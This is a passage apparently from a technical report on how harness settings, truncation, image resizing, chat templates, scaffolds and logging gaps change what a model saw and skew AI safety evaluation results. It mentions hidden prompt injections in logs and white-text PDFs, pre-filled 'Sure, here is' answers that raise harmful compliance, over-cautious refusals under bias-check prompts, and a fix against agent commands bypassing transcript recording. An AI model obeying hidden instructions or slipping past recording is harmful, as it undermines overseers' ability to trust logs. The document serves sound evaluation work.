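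Some tools run on the provider's computers, where the evaluator has less control. Inspect's web search uses the provider's search by default, so the same query from two models may return results from different search engines. Inspect now blocks one type of remote tool while an approval policy is active, because the provider would run the tool without the approver's review.

### Results that are too long

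A single command can produce more text than a model can usefully read, so most agent software limits the size of tool results. Inspect's default limit is 16,384 bytes. If a server has 2,000 files and each line of the file listing takes about 60 bytes, the model receives only about 270 lines, which may leave out a file called "DO_NOT_DELETE.txt". An investigator who runs the same command on a copy of the server sees the whole listing and may overestimate what the model knew.

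Output limits can also make a model look safer than it is. To test resistance to prompt injection, an evaluator might hide a malicious instruction in a long log file and check whether the agent obeys it. If the instruction is in the part the harness cuts, the agent passes without reading it. The evaluator can count the run as a pass only after checking that the instruction was in the model's input.

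Pydantic, a company that makes software for building agents, describes three ways of handling long results. The software can cut the text and keep the beginning, the end or both. It can save the full text and give the model a preview, along with tools for reading and searching the rest. Or it can have a language model, by default the one running the agent, write a summary. Cutting and summarising lose content. Saving the full text keeps everything available, but the model sees only the preview unless it uses the tools to read more.

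LangChain, another maker of agent software, publishes the notice that its software puts in place of an oversized tool result. The notice begins "Tool result too large" and gives the path of the saved file, with an instruction to read only part of it at a time. It also includes the beginning and end of the result, with a line showing how many lines are missing between them. An investigator can check the transcript to see whether the model later opened the file and which parts it requested. If the model never opened the file, it saw only the beginning and end of the result.

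The limits can differ between tools. Inspect has a bridge that lets other agent programs use its models and tools. Until October 2026, Inspect did not shorten the results of tools called through this bridge, though it shortened other results. An evaluator who repeated a test after the update could have given the model much less text without changing any settings.

Sometimes the record is shorter than the input. LangChain's software can send a copy of each tool result to other programs, including ones that audit the agent. LangChain says it caps the length of the output in this copy but includes the call's arguments in full. An audit log built from these copies may therefore lack an instruction that the model read near the end of a long file. In Inspect's log, the recorded input of earlier calls could change if an agent later edited an old message, for example to shorten it. UK AISI corrected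 this in October 2026.

### gpt-oss and its missing tools

Tool definitions and message formats can make a large difference to a model's score. On the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, gpt-oss-120b solved 26 percent of the programming problems in a generic open-source scaffold, compared with the 62.4 percent OpenAI had published. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) looked for the cause in the model's leaderboard logs, which contained 860 calls to apply_patch, a file-editing tool that the scaffold had never defined.

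According to Mavrin, the model made these calls because OpenAI had trained it to edit files with apply_patch, so it kept trying to use the tool whether or not it was available. The failed calls stopped when Mavrin supplied a version of the tool from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A safety evaluator might instead take such calls for hallucinations, or for attempts to gain abilities that the test had withheld.

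OpenAI had not disclosed which tools it used to obtain the published scores, so Mavrin tried to infer them from the model's behaviour. In one experiment, Mavrin gave the model 651 pieces of reasoning from agent logs, without any tool definitions, and recorded which tools it tried to call. The most common was container.exec (4.8 percent), which runs a command, followed by repo_browser.print_tree (3.4 percent), which lists the contents of a directory.

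Mavrin also asked the model to list its file-browsing tools. It produced more than 170 names, most of them invented, so Mavrin compared the names with the calls the model had made in earlier experiments. The model mentioned delete_file in 8.8 percent of its answers but never called it. Anyone relying on its answers would have believed that it knew a tool for deleting files.

The position of the definitions mattered too. OpenAI's guide to the format puts them in the developer message, but Mavrin found that the model did not call the tools reliably until the definitions were in the system message. The table shows how often the model called each tool when the prompt gave it a reason to.

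| Tool | No definition | Defined in the system message |
|---|---|---|
| print_tree (lists a directory) | 29.4% | 98.6% |
| search (searches files) | 3.8% | 58.8% |
| open_file (opens a file) | 1.2% | 21.2% |

Mavrin gives no figures for the developer message, so the size of that effect is unknown, but the finding is still relevant to safety tests. An evaluator may offer gpt-oss a dangerous tool to see whether the model will use it. If the server puts the tool's definition in the developer message, the model may not use the tool because of where the definition is, and the evaluator may mistake this for restraint. The log's list of tools would look the same wherever the server put the definition.

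Mavrin then wrote a harness that gives gpt-oss these tools and exchanges messages in the model's own format, without converting them to the Chat Completions API format. With high reasoning effort, the smaller gpt-oss-20b solved 60.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified (margin of error 56.2 to 64.8 percent), compared with 60.7 percent in OpenAI's published results. With medium effort, it solved 53.3 percent, compared with OpenAI's 53.2 percent. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, it scored 91.7 percent with tools, compared with OpenAI's 90.4 percent. These results are good evidence that people outside OpenAI can reproduce its scores with suitable software.

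Mavrin changed the tools and the format together, so the study does not show which change mattered most. The new harness also retries malformed calls up to ten times. With high reasoning effort, it also restarted runs that had filled the context window, repeating this until the agent gave a final answer. Retries can have a large effect by themselves, as Gupta and colleagues found when they repaired mangled calls from gpt-oss-120b. The study also does not compare the same model in two scaffolds. The 26 percent figure is for the larger model, and Mavrin assumes that the smaller one would do no better in the generic scaffold.

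Retries need care in a safety test. Mavrin's harness treats a reply with neither a tool call nor a final answer as an error and prompts the model again. This is sensible in a programming test, but in the file-server test such a reply might contain the model's objection to touching the payroll folder. If the harness keeps prompting until the model issues a command, it could cause a violation that the model had hesitated to commit.

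### Images that shrink before the model sees them

Providers divide an image into small squares or tiles and limit how many a model receives. If an image is too large, the provider's server usually shrinks it first. The log may contain the original image, with details that were too small for the model to read.

Suppose the user in the file-server test attaches a 3,840 by 2,160 pixel screenshot from a 4K monitor. A line at the bottom reads "The folder 'old' holds the only payroll backup", and its capital letters are 12 pixels high. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, Claude models before version 4.7 accept images of at most 1,568 squares, each 28 by 28 pixels. The screenshot needs 138 columns and 78 rows, or 10,764 squares, so the server shrinks it to 1,456 by 819 pixels, which reduces the capital letters to about 4.5 pixels high.

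Other models receive the same screenshot at different sizes. The table applies Anthropic's and OpenAI's current rules for an image sent with default settings.

| Model | Size of the image after resizing | Height of the letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3,840 × 2,160 (unchanged) | 12 pixels |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576 × 1,449 | 8 pixels |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,048 × 1,152 | 6.4 pixels |
| Claude before 4.7 | 1,456 × 819 | 4.5 pixels |
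| GPT-5.1 | 1,365 × 768 | 4.3 pixels |

At four or five pixels, neighbouring letters blur together, so GPT-5.1 and the older Claude models probably could not read the warning. A person who opens the original image in the log can read it easily. If one of these models deletes "old" and GPT-6 Astra leaves it alone, the newer model may seem more careful, even though the difference could come entirely from the size of the image. Anthropic warns that resizing can make text less legible, and OpenAI advises developers to enlarge small text.

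Google limits the tokens per image instead of publishing pixel sizes. According to Google's *Media resolution*, Gemini 3 and 4 models use about 1,120 tokens per image by default. The highest setting allows 2,240, which Google recommends for operating a computer. An evaluator who keeps the default may therefore give Gemini half the recommended tokens for each screenshot.

Claude's server can shrink an image even when its longest side is within the limit, because the server also limits the number of squares an image can take up. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of a scanned A4 page measuring 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. Both sides are below the 1,568-pixel limit for older models, but the page needs 2,145 squares, which is too many, so the server shrinks it to 924 by 1,307. The guide includes a short program that an evaluator can use to calculate the size the model received.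 The evaluator can also set an option that makes the server reject an oversized image instead of shrinking it.

Some information from an image file does not reach the model, whatever the image's size. Claude sees only the first frame of an animation. Neither Claude nor OpenAI's models receive an image's metadata, and OpenAI's models do not receive its original file name either. If the log shows an attachment called "confidential_payroll.png", the model may have had no indication that the picture was confidential.

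The harness can also change the order of a message's contents. Until October 2026, some of Inspect's standard prompt functions moved a message's text after its images, even if the evaluator had put the text first. UK AISI warns that results may shift when evaluators repeat such tests with the corrected version. Anthropic says Claude works best when images come before text, so the bug may have helped some models a little.

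### Clicks and old screenshots

A model that operates a desktop through screenshots usually specifies where to click as a position in pixels. Claude gives this position for the image it received. With Anthropic's newest desktop tools, the server rejects oversized screenshots, so the evaluator's software has to shrink them and convert Claude's positions back to the real screen. For a 4K screen and a recent Claude model, a click at (1000, 600) should become a click at about (1491, 894). If the software skips the conversion, the click lands above and to the left of its target. A click meant for "Cancel" could hit "Delete", and the transcript would show the deletion but not the missing conversion that caused it.

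Inspect used to click at the edge of the screen when given a position outside it. Since October 2026, it has rejected such positions, which makes this type of error easier to notice.

A list of requested actions may also differ from what happened. Claude can request several desktop actions in one turn, such as selecting a folder, pressing the delete key and confirming. If the first action fails, Inspect skips the rest and sends Claude the message "Not executed: an earlier computer action in this turn failed." Evaluators should include the skipped actions when counting attempts but not when measuring harm.

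By default, Inspect's desktop tool sends the model only the latest screenshot. Suppose the model reads the legal-hold notice for the "archive" folder in a window, then closes the window. The next screenshot replaces the one showing the notice, so unless the model wrote the rule down, its input no longer contains the rule after a single action, long before compaction would normally start.

The log may still show every screenshot, even if the model received only some of them. A reader needs to know the value of `max_screenshots`, which limits how many the model receives, to judge a later deletion fairly. An evaluator can raise or remove the limit, but each screenshot adds tokens, and Anthropic's server applies a stricter size limit to requests with more than 20 images.

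Other tools can have similar rules. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.tool* describes an optional function called `model_input`, which determines how Inspect presents a tool's earlier results to the model. Anyone who builds a tool can write one, so evaluators using someone else's tool should check for one.

### PDFs, documents and spreadsheets

When a model is given a PDF, it usually receives both an image of each page and the extracted text, as Anthropic's *PDF support* and OpenAI's *File inputs* explain. The text keeps small print readable even if the page image is too coarse. A scanned page may have no text to extract, leaving the model with only the image. Evaluators cannot choose the dimensions of these page images for Claude. OpenAI uses high detail by default for GPT-5.6 and later models and low detail for earlier ones, so a newer model may do better on a scanned contract partly because it receives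 a sharper image.

Text extraction might also give the model text that a person would miss. White text on a white background is invisible to anyone viewing the PDF, but it is still in the file, so the provider may extract it and pass it to the model. Someone who opens the attachment to find out why an agent suddenly changed course could see nothing unusual.

Whether a model sees the pictures in a PDF can depend on how the PDF is sent. Converse, an interface to Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, gives Claude only the text of a PDF unless the developer turns on citations. Anthropic estimates that a three-page PDF takes about 1,000 tokens as text and about 7,000 with page images, so the token count in a log can help show which version the model received. The Claude app processes PDFs of more than 100 pages as text only, while Anthropic's API can handle up to 600 pages with images. Someone who uses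 the app to check a result from the API may therefore be giving Claude a different version of the document. For example, if a diagram in a 200-page PDF marks the payroll server in red as off limits, Claude would see the diagram through the API but not in the app.

OpenAI's Responses API extracts only the text from Word documents and presentations, leaving out pictures and charts. OpenAI recommends converting these files to PDF if the charts matter. Two evaluators who attach the same report, one as a Word file and the other as a PDF, therefore give the model different evidence.

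Spreadsheets lose more because the Responses API reads at most the first 1,000 rows of each sheet, then adds information about the column headings and a model-written summary. Suppose the user attaches a spreadsheet of folders that nobody may delete, and "archive" is on row 1,200. The attachment in the log contains the rule, but the model would see it only if the summary mentioned that folder. An evaluator can avoid this by putting the rows in the message as text, where a reader can also see them.

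## How far safety results move when the input changes

Kimi K2 lost most of its tool calls because of a mismatch between template and server, and gpt-oss-120b solved fewer than half as many programming problems in a generic scaffold as OpenAI had reported. Safety scores might vary less. To find out, researchers give a model the same test items several times and change only what surrounds them, such as the system prompt, template or scaffold.

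### Refusals under different prompts and templates

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) compared five open models in this way. Its test has 440 requests that a model might be expected to refuse, ten on each of 44 topics such as fraud and harassment. A second model classifies each answer by whether it gives real help with the request. The table shows the percentage of requests each model helped with.

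| Model | No system prompt | Prompt asking for safety and helpfulness | Prompt asking only for helpfulness | Template markers removed | Answer begun with "Sure, here is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 22 | 9 | 11 | 22 | 76 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 19 | 34 | 33 | 84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14 | 2 | 10 | 44 | 62 |
| Llama 2 70B | 12 | 4 | 7 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemma 7B | 18 | 11 | 15 | 26 | 37 |

Adding a system prompt cut the rate by 2 to 16 points (before rounding). Every model refused more even when the prompt mentioned only helpfulness, not safety, and that prompt halved the rate for Llama 3 8B. A default line like the one in Qwen2.5's template could therefore make a model look more cautious, although its wording suggests the opposite.

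The main SORRY-Bench ranking of 56 models mixes these conditions. Following common open-source practice, Xie and colleagues gave the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Qwen models the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and gave most other models none. In the ranking, one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo helped with 16 percent of requests and Llama 3 8B with 22 percent. With a system prompt about helpfulness, Llama 3 8B would have helped with 11 percent and ranked ahead of that version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Xie and colleagues list the prompts they used, so a reader can take this into account.

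Removing the template's markers tripled the rate at which Llama 2 7B helped, slightly lowered the rate for Llama 3 70B, and had no effect on Llama 3 8B. Llama 2 7B helped less often than Llama 3 8B with the correct template, but twice as often as Llama 3 8B without the markers. An evaluator whose server dropped the markers would therefore have drawn the opposite conclusion about which of the two is safer.

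Starting the answer for the model had the largest effect. If a log shows a supplied opening such as "Sure, here is" as part of the model's reply, a reader would think the model had agreed to help in its own words.

Little of this variation is due to chance. Xie and colleagues tested 26 open models three times each and found that the random choice of tokens generally made a negligible difference to the rates.

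### Models with further training

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on school maths problems, using a template with only the model's chat markers. They gave the original and the fine-tuned model 400 harmful requests in five templates. GPT-4 rated how harmful each answer was on a scale from 1 to 5, and the table gives the percentage rated 5.

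| Template during the test | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, minimal wording | 11.75 | 34.08 |
| Plain text, wording from the Alpaca project | 16.25 | 33.50 |
| Chat markers | 2.75 | 11.00 |
| Chat markers, Alpaca wording | 4.75 | 20.50 |
| Chat markers and a safety prompt | 0.00 | 1.08 |

The same fine-tuned model gives a very harmful answer to either 1 percent or 34 percent of the requests, depending on the template. Two evaluators who used different templates and counted correctly could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether training on maths damages the model's safety.

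The choice of requests matters too. On AdvBench, an older set of 520 harmful requests, the same fine-tuned model stayed between 0 and 3.5 percent in all five templates. An evaluator who compared the templates only on AdvBench would have thought the template had little effect.

Safety results can also depend on the format used in training, which a record of the test input does not contain. When Lyu and colleagues used the same safety prompt in every test, the rate was 18.08 percent if training had also included the prompt and 1.08 percent if it had not. They therefore recommend leaving the safety prompt out of training and adding it afterwards.

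Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that safety results varied surprisingly even after seemingly inconsequential changes to the fine-tuning setup. A difference between two fine-tuned models may therefore have nothing to do with the factor an evaluator meant to study. The researchers averaged their results over three training runs, a sensible precaution.

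In September 2026, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues tested how templates affect distilled models in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the output of a larger "teacher". The researchers distilled three students on harmless instructions, once with the chat template and once without. They then tested the originals and both distilled versions with and without the template, using SORRY-Bench and HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. The figures are the percentage of requests the model helped with.

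| Student | Version | SORRY-Bench, chat template | SORRY-Bench, no chat template | HarmBench, chat template | HarmBench, no chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 26.7 | 35.2 | 12.2 | 35.4 |
| | Distilled with template | 30.9 | 54.4 | 39.8 | 42.6 |
| | Distilled without | 27.4 | 50.6 | 29.8 | 33.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Original | 16.0 | 19.9 | 11.6 | 17.8 |
| | Distilled with template | 51.4 | 71.5 | 19.6 | 27.6 |
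| | Distilled without | 19.2 | 41.0 | 14.3 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Original | 36.3 | 44.9 | 17.7 | 33.9 |
| | Distilled with template | 41.0 | 54.1 | 30.8 | 38.6 |
| | Distilled without | 34.9 | 57.7 | 17.8 | 38.4 |

In all 18 comparisons, the model helped more often without the chat template, by 3 to 24 points.

The test format also affects the study's main conclusion, that distilling with the chat template damages safety more than distilling without it. The conclusion holds for all three students when the test uses the chat template. When the test leaves the template out, distilling with it does less damage than distilling without it for Gemma on HarmBench and for Qwen on SORRY-Bench. Someone who repeated those two comparisons with a broken template would recommend the wrong training method.

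A partly broken template can weaken safety more than a missing one. On HarmBench, the original Qwen model helped with 17.7 percent of harmful requests in the full template and 32.1 percent with no template. When Budathoki and colleagues removed only the markers that identify the user and the assistant, the rate rose to 48.8 percent. The original Gemma model's rate stayed between 11.6 and 17.8 percent throughout. Because some models can be this sensitive to a partial template, an evaluator needs to confirm more than that the server applied some template.

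These students are small, with two to three billion parameters, and larger models may be less affected. Missing markers barely affected the two Llama 3 models in the SORRY-Bench comparison, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters.

### Six models in four set-ups

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested larger models and changed the scaffold. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each was to answer 2,617 test items in each of four set-ups, for a planned total of 62,808 answers.

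The items come from four benchmarks. BBQ has 800 questions that test whether a model relies on social stereotypes, and TruthfulQA has 817 about common misconceptions. Another 500 questions test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses. The last 500 items test whether the model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

In the simplest set-up, the model receives the item and answers it. In the second, called ReAct, it reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a text search and a notepad. In the third, a copy of the model criticises the answer, and the model may revise it once. In the fourth, called map-reduce, the model splits the item into smaller questions, separate calls answer those, and a final call combines the results.

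Gringras registered the hypotheses before collecting the data and lists where the study departed from the plan. For instance, a configuration error limited every answer to 1,024 tokens, although the plan allowed 2,048 for the scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.6 helped to build the test software, which might favour that model, so Gringras repeated the analysis without it.

Two of the scaffolds made little difference on average. The share of safe answers was 75.9 percent without a scaffold, 75.1 percent with ReAct and 75.0 percent with the critic. Gringras had decided in advance that a change of less than two points would not matter, and both changes were smaller than that. With map-reduce, the share fell to 68.6 percent, or one additional unsafe answer in every 14. Excluding Opus, the drop was 5.6 points instead of 7.3.

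The averages hide larger changes that cancel out. The critic raised the score on TruthfulQA from 83.5 to 87.6 percent, but it lowered accuracy from 84.9 to 67.9 percent on BBQ questions whose text contains the answer. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, so a company that relied on the average could miss a large change in its own model. Opus resisted the user's opinion in 49.0 percent of cases without a scaffold and 32.2 percent with map-reduce, while Llama 4 rose from 11.0 to 29.8 percent.

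Much of the loss under map-reduce seems to come from missing text. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and when the model split a question into smaller ones, it usually left out the answer options. Gringras traced 150 questions through the scaffold and found signs of the options in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the calls that answered the smaller questions.

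To test this explanation, Gringras put the options back into those calls, with a note to consider them, and ran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA on five models. The table shows how many answers were safe.

| Model | No scaffold | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
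| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Opus recovered almost completely, while Llama 4 did not recover at all. The note may also have helped, so the experiment can't establish how much of the recovery came from the options alone. Still, it shows that changing the scaffold's input can reverse most of an apparent loss of safety in some models.

A log might not reveal the problem. The final call in map-reduce receives the whole question with all its options, so a transcript containing only the question, that call and the answer would look complete. To find the problem, the reader would also need the inputs to the intermediate calls.

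Gringras also tested how much the scaffold's wording matters. On 300 BBQ questions, a chain of four calls with neutral instructions changed each model's accuracy by less than four points. When the same four calls contained strongly worded instructions to check for bias, accuracy fell in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. The models had become too cautious, answering "unknown" to 31.6 percent of the questions whose text gave the answer, up from 9.4 percent. Similar instructions to look for misconceptions improved every model's score on TruthfulQA, by up to 18.7 points. The wording of a scaffold's instructions is therefore much more useful to know than the number of calls it made.

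In a smaller experiment, five models answered 220 questions both with and without answer options. Without options, they resisted the user's opinion in 53.3 percent of the sycophancy answers, compared with 33.7 percent with options. The top model also changed, from GPT-5.2 with options (57.1 percent, against 42.1 for Opus) to Opus without them (75.0 percent, against 60.0 for GPT-5.2). A program graded the multiple-choice answers and another model graded the free-form ones, so some of the difference may come from grading.

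None of these benchmarks measures scheming or dangerous capabilities, and Gringras leaves open whether those results are equally sensitive.

### Faults that changed the results

Gringras also reports several faults in the same study. In a side experiment, four models answered BBQ questions inside three widely used agent frameworks (CrewAI, LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK). None of the models ever chose "unknown", the correct answer when the text doesn't settle the question, because the answer options were missing from the prompt. The data file stored them in a separate field, and the software that loaded the questions had not copied them. It looked as though the frameworks made the models far more biased, until Gringras read the exact text sent to the models and found the error.

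Two other faults affected the main data. For 66 of GPT-5.2's sycophancy answers, the stored prompt belonged to a different question. Only a stored prompt can reveal this kind of mix-up, because the answer may look normal. In the second fault, Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered the 2,000 sycophancy items meant for Gemini 3 Pro. A record of the input text alone would not show which model answered.

Gringras removed both sets of answers. After these and other exclusions, 60,112 answers remained for the analysis. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras's post about an early version of the study, reported that before the removal all three scaffolds made the models less sycophantic, by 2.1 to 2.5 points. In the later version, the improvements are 0.3 points for ReAct, 2.1 for the critic and 0.4 for map-reduce, and only the critic's is statistically significant.

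The post also describes a maths test that three government bodies, the American, British and Singaporean members of the international network of AI safety institutes, ran on the same model in late 2024. Each institute included eight worked examples in the prompt, but their results differed. Together they traced the discrepancy to differences in token limits, which are part of the request, and in how their software extracted the answers for grading. The institutes concluded that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

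Token limits also affected Gringras's results for Gemini. Gringras ran the model through three services, and the limit of 1,024 tokens applied to multiple-choice questions sent through OpenRouter. The software could not read 3.0 percent of the answers from OpenRouter, compared with 0.6 percent from each of Google's two services. Gringras counted unreadable answers as unsafe, and by that count ReAct made Gemini 1.6 points less safe on the multiple-choice benchmarks. With the unreadable answers left out, ReAct made Gemini 0.6 points safer.

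In most of these cases, someone investigated because a result looked odd, such as a score of exactly zero or a disagreement among three institutes about the same model. The fault in gpt-oss-120b's tool calls was found in a similar way, after cache reuse dropped unexpectedly. A fault that moves a refusal rate from 20 to 26 percent would not look odd, so nobody would have a reason to read the prompts.

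### When only some runs are faulty

Many faults affect only part of a test. A harness may shorten the history only in long runs, or a company may send some requests to a server with an outdated template. The result then mixes two different tests.

Suppose an evaluator runs the file-server test 1,000 times, and in 10 percent of the runs the rule about the payroll folder never reaches the model. These numbers are invented. With the rule, the model opens the folder in 2 percent of runs, and without it in 50 percent. The 900 correct runs produce 18 violations and the 100 faulty ones produce 50, so the evaluator counts 68 and reports a rate of 6.8 percent:

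0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 2% = 5.0% + 1.8% = 6.8%

The reported rate is more than three times the true rate. Anyone who reads the 68 transcripts to learn why the model disobeys will mostly be studying runs in which it had no rule to follow.

More runs would not correct the number, because the confidence interval accounts only for chance. If the share of faults stayed the same, going from 1,000 runs to 10,000 would narrow the 95 percent interval from about 5.2–8.4 percent to 6.3–7.3 percent, making the evaluator more confident in the wrong number.

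An evaluator also can't tell from the total alone what caused it. If 5 percent of runs lacked the rule and the model broke it in 98 percent of those, the result would again be 6.8 percent. It would be the same if every run had contained the rule and the model had broken it that often. With an exact record, the evaluator can tell these three situations apart by separating the runs and counting each group.

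A fault can also hide bad behaviour. If the command tool is missing from 10 percent of the runs, the model cannot open the folder in those runs, and a true rate of 20 percent appears as 18 percent, a difference few people would notice.

Gringras's sycophancy results are an example of this arithmetic. In the early version, one sixth of the answers given without a scaffold came from the wrong Gemini model, which resisted the user's opinion in only 6.0 percent of cases. The other five models averaged 33.8 percent, so the average of all six was 29.2 percent, the figure in the post. The mixed-up GPT-5.2 prompts had a much smaller effect. That model's score was 42.6 percent in the post and 42.5 percent after the correction.

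Separating the runs afterwards is harder when the fault is not random. If the rule disappears only in long runs, those runs may also have fuller disks and more failed commands, which could make the model more likely to open the folder even if the rule were present. The evaluator would then need to repeat some long runs with the rule in place to find out how much its absence mattered.

### Is this only prompt sensitivity?

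A sceptic could reply that evaluators have known for years that language models react to every change in wording, and that a broken template is just one more example. This is right about the mechanism, and an input fault is not necessarily worse than a typing error. In SORRY-Bench, deliberate spelling mistakes in the requests raised Gemma 7B's rate of harmful help by 12 points, while missing template markers raised it by 8. For Llama 3 8B, the increases were 8 points and zero.

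An evaluator who knows what varied can report it. For example, Xie and colleagues' figures would let an evaluator report that Llama 2 7B helped with 2 to 44 percent of the requests, depending on the system prompt and template. A company that plans to use the model with a safety prompt can then find the result for that setup. If nobody recorded the variation, the evaluator has a single number from somewhere in that range and cannot say where. A second evaluator who gets a different number can't tell whether the model changed or only the input did.

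An evaluator could try to reconstruct the range later by testing the likely variants. This is possible with open models if the evaluator still has the right version, but it covers only the variants someone thinks of. Few evaluators would have thought to test both of OpenAI's interfaces before researchers saw a fine-tuned model's bad grammar almost disappear in one of them.

A range is also of little use to someone judging a single transcript. If the model deleted the payroll folder, the reader needs to know whether the rule was in that input, which the average effect of leaving it out doesn't show.

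The case for keeping an exact record is weaker where changes to the input have little effect on the results. In Gringras's experiment with 220 questions, the multiple-choice total was 772 correct or safe answers out of 1,100, whether the model was called normally or was sent the full question three times and its answers combined in a fourth call. A missing record of the extra calls would hardly matter for an average score on such a test.

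However, an evaluator has to measure an effect before calling it small, and the result may not hold for other models or other changes. Removing template markers tripled Llama 2 7B's rate but did not affect Llama 3 8B's. Of the six models, Opus lost the least accuracy when the scaffold included an instruction to look for bias, but the most overall under map-reduce.

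## What current evaluation tools record

Evaluators need a record that lets them tell faulty runs from sound ones. Nearly every tool can save the conversation. Fewer save the input to each model call as the scaffold prepared it, and even fewer save rendered prompts or token IDs.

### Two accounts of each run in Inspect

Inspect, an evaluation tool that UK AISI develops with Meridian Labs, logs each run in two forms. The message history is a single list that starts with the evaluator's prompt and ends with the model's last answer. The event list is a longer record of what happened, and its entry for each model call includes the messages, tools and settings for that call.

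The message history and the entry for a model call can show different input. In the legal-hold example, Inspect cleared the text of a notice from the model's input before the model deleted the "archive" folder. The message history still contains the whole notice, but the entry for the call that led to the deletion does not. A reader can check that entry to see whether the model could still see the notice.

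The message history has sometimes contained the wrong conversation. For example, the programming agent opencode makes a separate model call to generate a title for each session, and that call could replace the agent's real conversation in the state Inspect kept for it. UK AISI released a first fix in July 2026 and a second in August. The second covers agents that alter the task prompt, as opencode does by putting it in quotation marks. Until July 2026, when Inspect recovered a crashed run in which several agents had been working at once, it took the history from whichever agent had called the model last.

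A single list also works poorly for runs with many agents. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a research run in which an agent deployed sub-agents 79 times. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89 percent of them in the sub-agents' work, so someone who read only the main agent's conversation would have missed most of what the model wrote.

Related tools can use the word "messages" to mean different things. Meridian Labs' *Capturing Transcripts* describes a recorder that developers can add to their own code. Its message field holds only the input and output of the last model call, so if the software summarised the conversation before that call, the field contains the summary but not the original messages. The recorder keeps the earlier calls in its list of events. It also takes the model name from the last call unless the developer sets one, so if an agent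 uses a cheaper model to write a closing summary, the whole transcript could carry that model's name.

### Raw requests in Inspect

The entry for a model call uses Inspect's own format, so it shows that the evaluator requested a reasoning effort of "none" but not what Inspect sent to Google instead, which is in the raw API request. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that Inspect by default saves the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. Since April 2026, the limit has been the first five calls. The option `--log-model-api` saves every call, and `--no-log-model-api` saves only those that end in an error.

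UK AISI chose this default to save storage, and a few calls are enough to check that Inspect is sending the expected data. They would show a fault in every call, such as a missing system prompt, but not one that appears only later in a run. If the file-server test runs 1,000 times with forty calls each, Inspect makes 40,000 calls and keeps five raw requests, plus any that failed. Inspect normally works on several test items at once, so the five are probably the opening calls of different runs, sent before any compaction.

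Since October 2026, Inspect has also saved the provider's ID for each request and response, even when it does not save the raw call. A provider that kept its own records could use these IDs to find the call, but the IDs alone don't show the input. Another field records whether Inspect took the answer from its cache of earlier responses. If it did, no model received the input during that run, and changes to the provider's template or hidden instructions after the original response could not have affected the answer.

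Inspect cannot save a rendered prompt that a provider creates on its own computers. With an open model, the evaluator can write the finished prompt and send it through an older type of interface that applies no chat template, so the raw request contains the rendered prompt. Since July 2026, the evaluator can also attach token IDs to a message, and Inspect sends them in place of text. This gives much better control over the input, but the evaluator has to apply the chat template correctly, and the test no longer shows how the model behaves behind a provider's normal chat service.

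An easier method may be possible with vLLM, which can return the token IDs it used. In September 2026, UK AISI added a command-line option for including extra fields in a request. An evaluator could try using this option to request the IDs from vLLM, turn on full raw logging, and run a short trial to check that the IDs appear in the saved responses.

### Images, duplicates and shortened output

Inspect saves full copies of images by default, but an evaluator can turn this off with `--no-log-images`. Since October 2026, this option has also covered images in tool results, so if it is used with an agent that operates a desktop, the log omits the screenshots the agent based its clicks on. A saved image may also be larger than the one the model received, because the provider can shrink it after Inspect sends it.

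Each model call repeats most of the earlier conversation, so a log that stored every input separately would grow very quickly. In the file-server test, the first call might contain two messages, and each later call adds two more. Over forty calls, the inputs contain 1,640 messages in total:

2 + 4 + 6 + … + 80 = 1,640

Only 80 of these messages are distinct. Since April 2026, Inspect has removed the duplicates, which, together with better compression, makes typical agent logs about ten times smaller.

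The complete inputs are still available, but a program has to reassemble them. Inspect stores images and other large content in separate attachments, so a program that reads the events directly may find a reference where it expected text. Until September 2026, Inspect's function for restoring attachments discarded the raw API calls, so an investigator who used it to open a log could have concluded that the evaluator had never saved those calls. Opening the original file with a newer version of Inspect should recover them.

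Some entries are shorter than what the model received. Inspect keeps a separate entry for each command it runs in the agent's sandbox, and UK AISI limits the output in that entry to 100 lines. For the server with 2,000 files, the sandbox entry would therefore show less than half of the roughly 270 lines of the file listing that the model received. The entry for the tool call gives the size of the result before and after shortening, so a reader can tell that the model did not see the whole listing.

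A command can also be missing from the transcript altogether. On 28 October 2026, UK AISI released a fix to "prevent agent commands from bypassing transcript recording and output checks". It didn't explain in the release notes how an agent could do this, or say whether any had. So a command's absence from a log made before that date is slightly weaker evidence that the agent never ran it.

### Changes during and after a run

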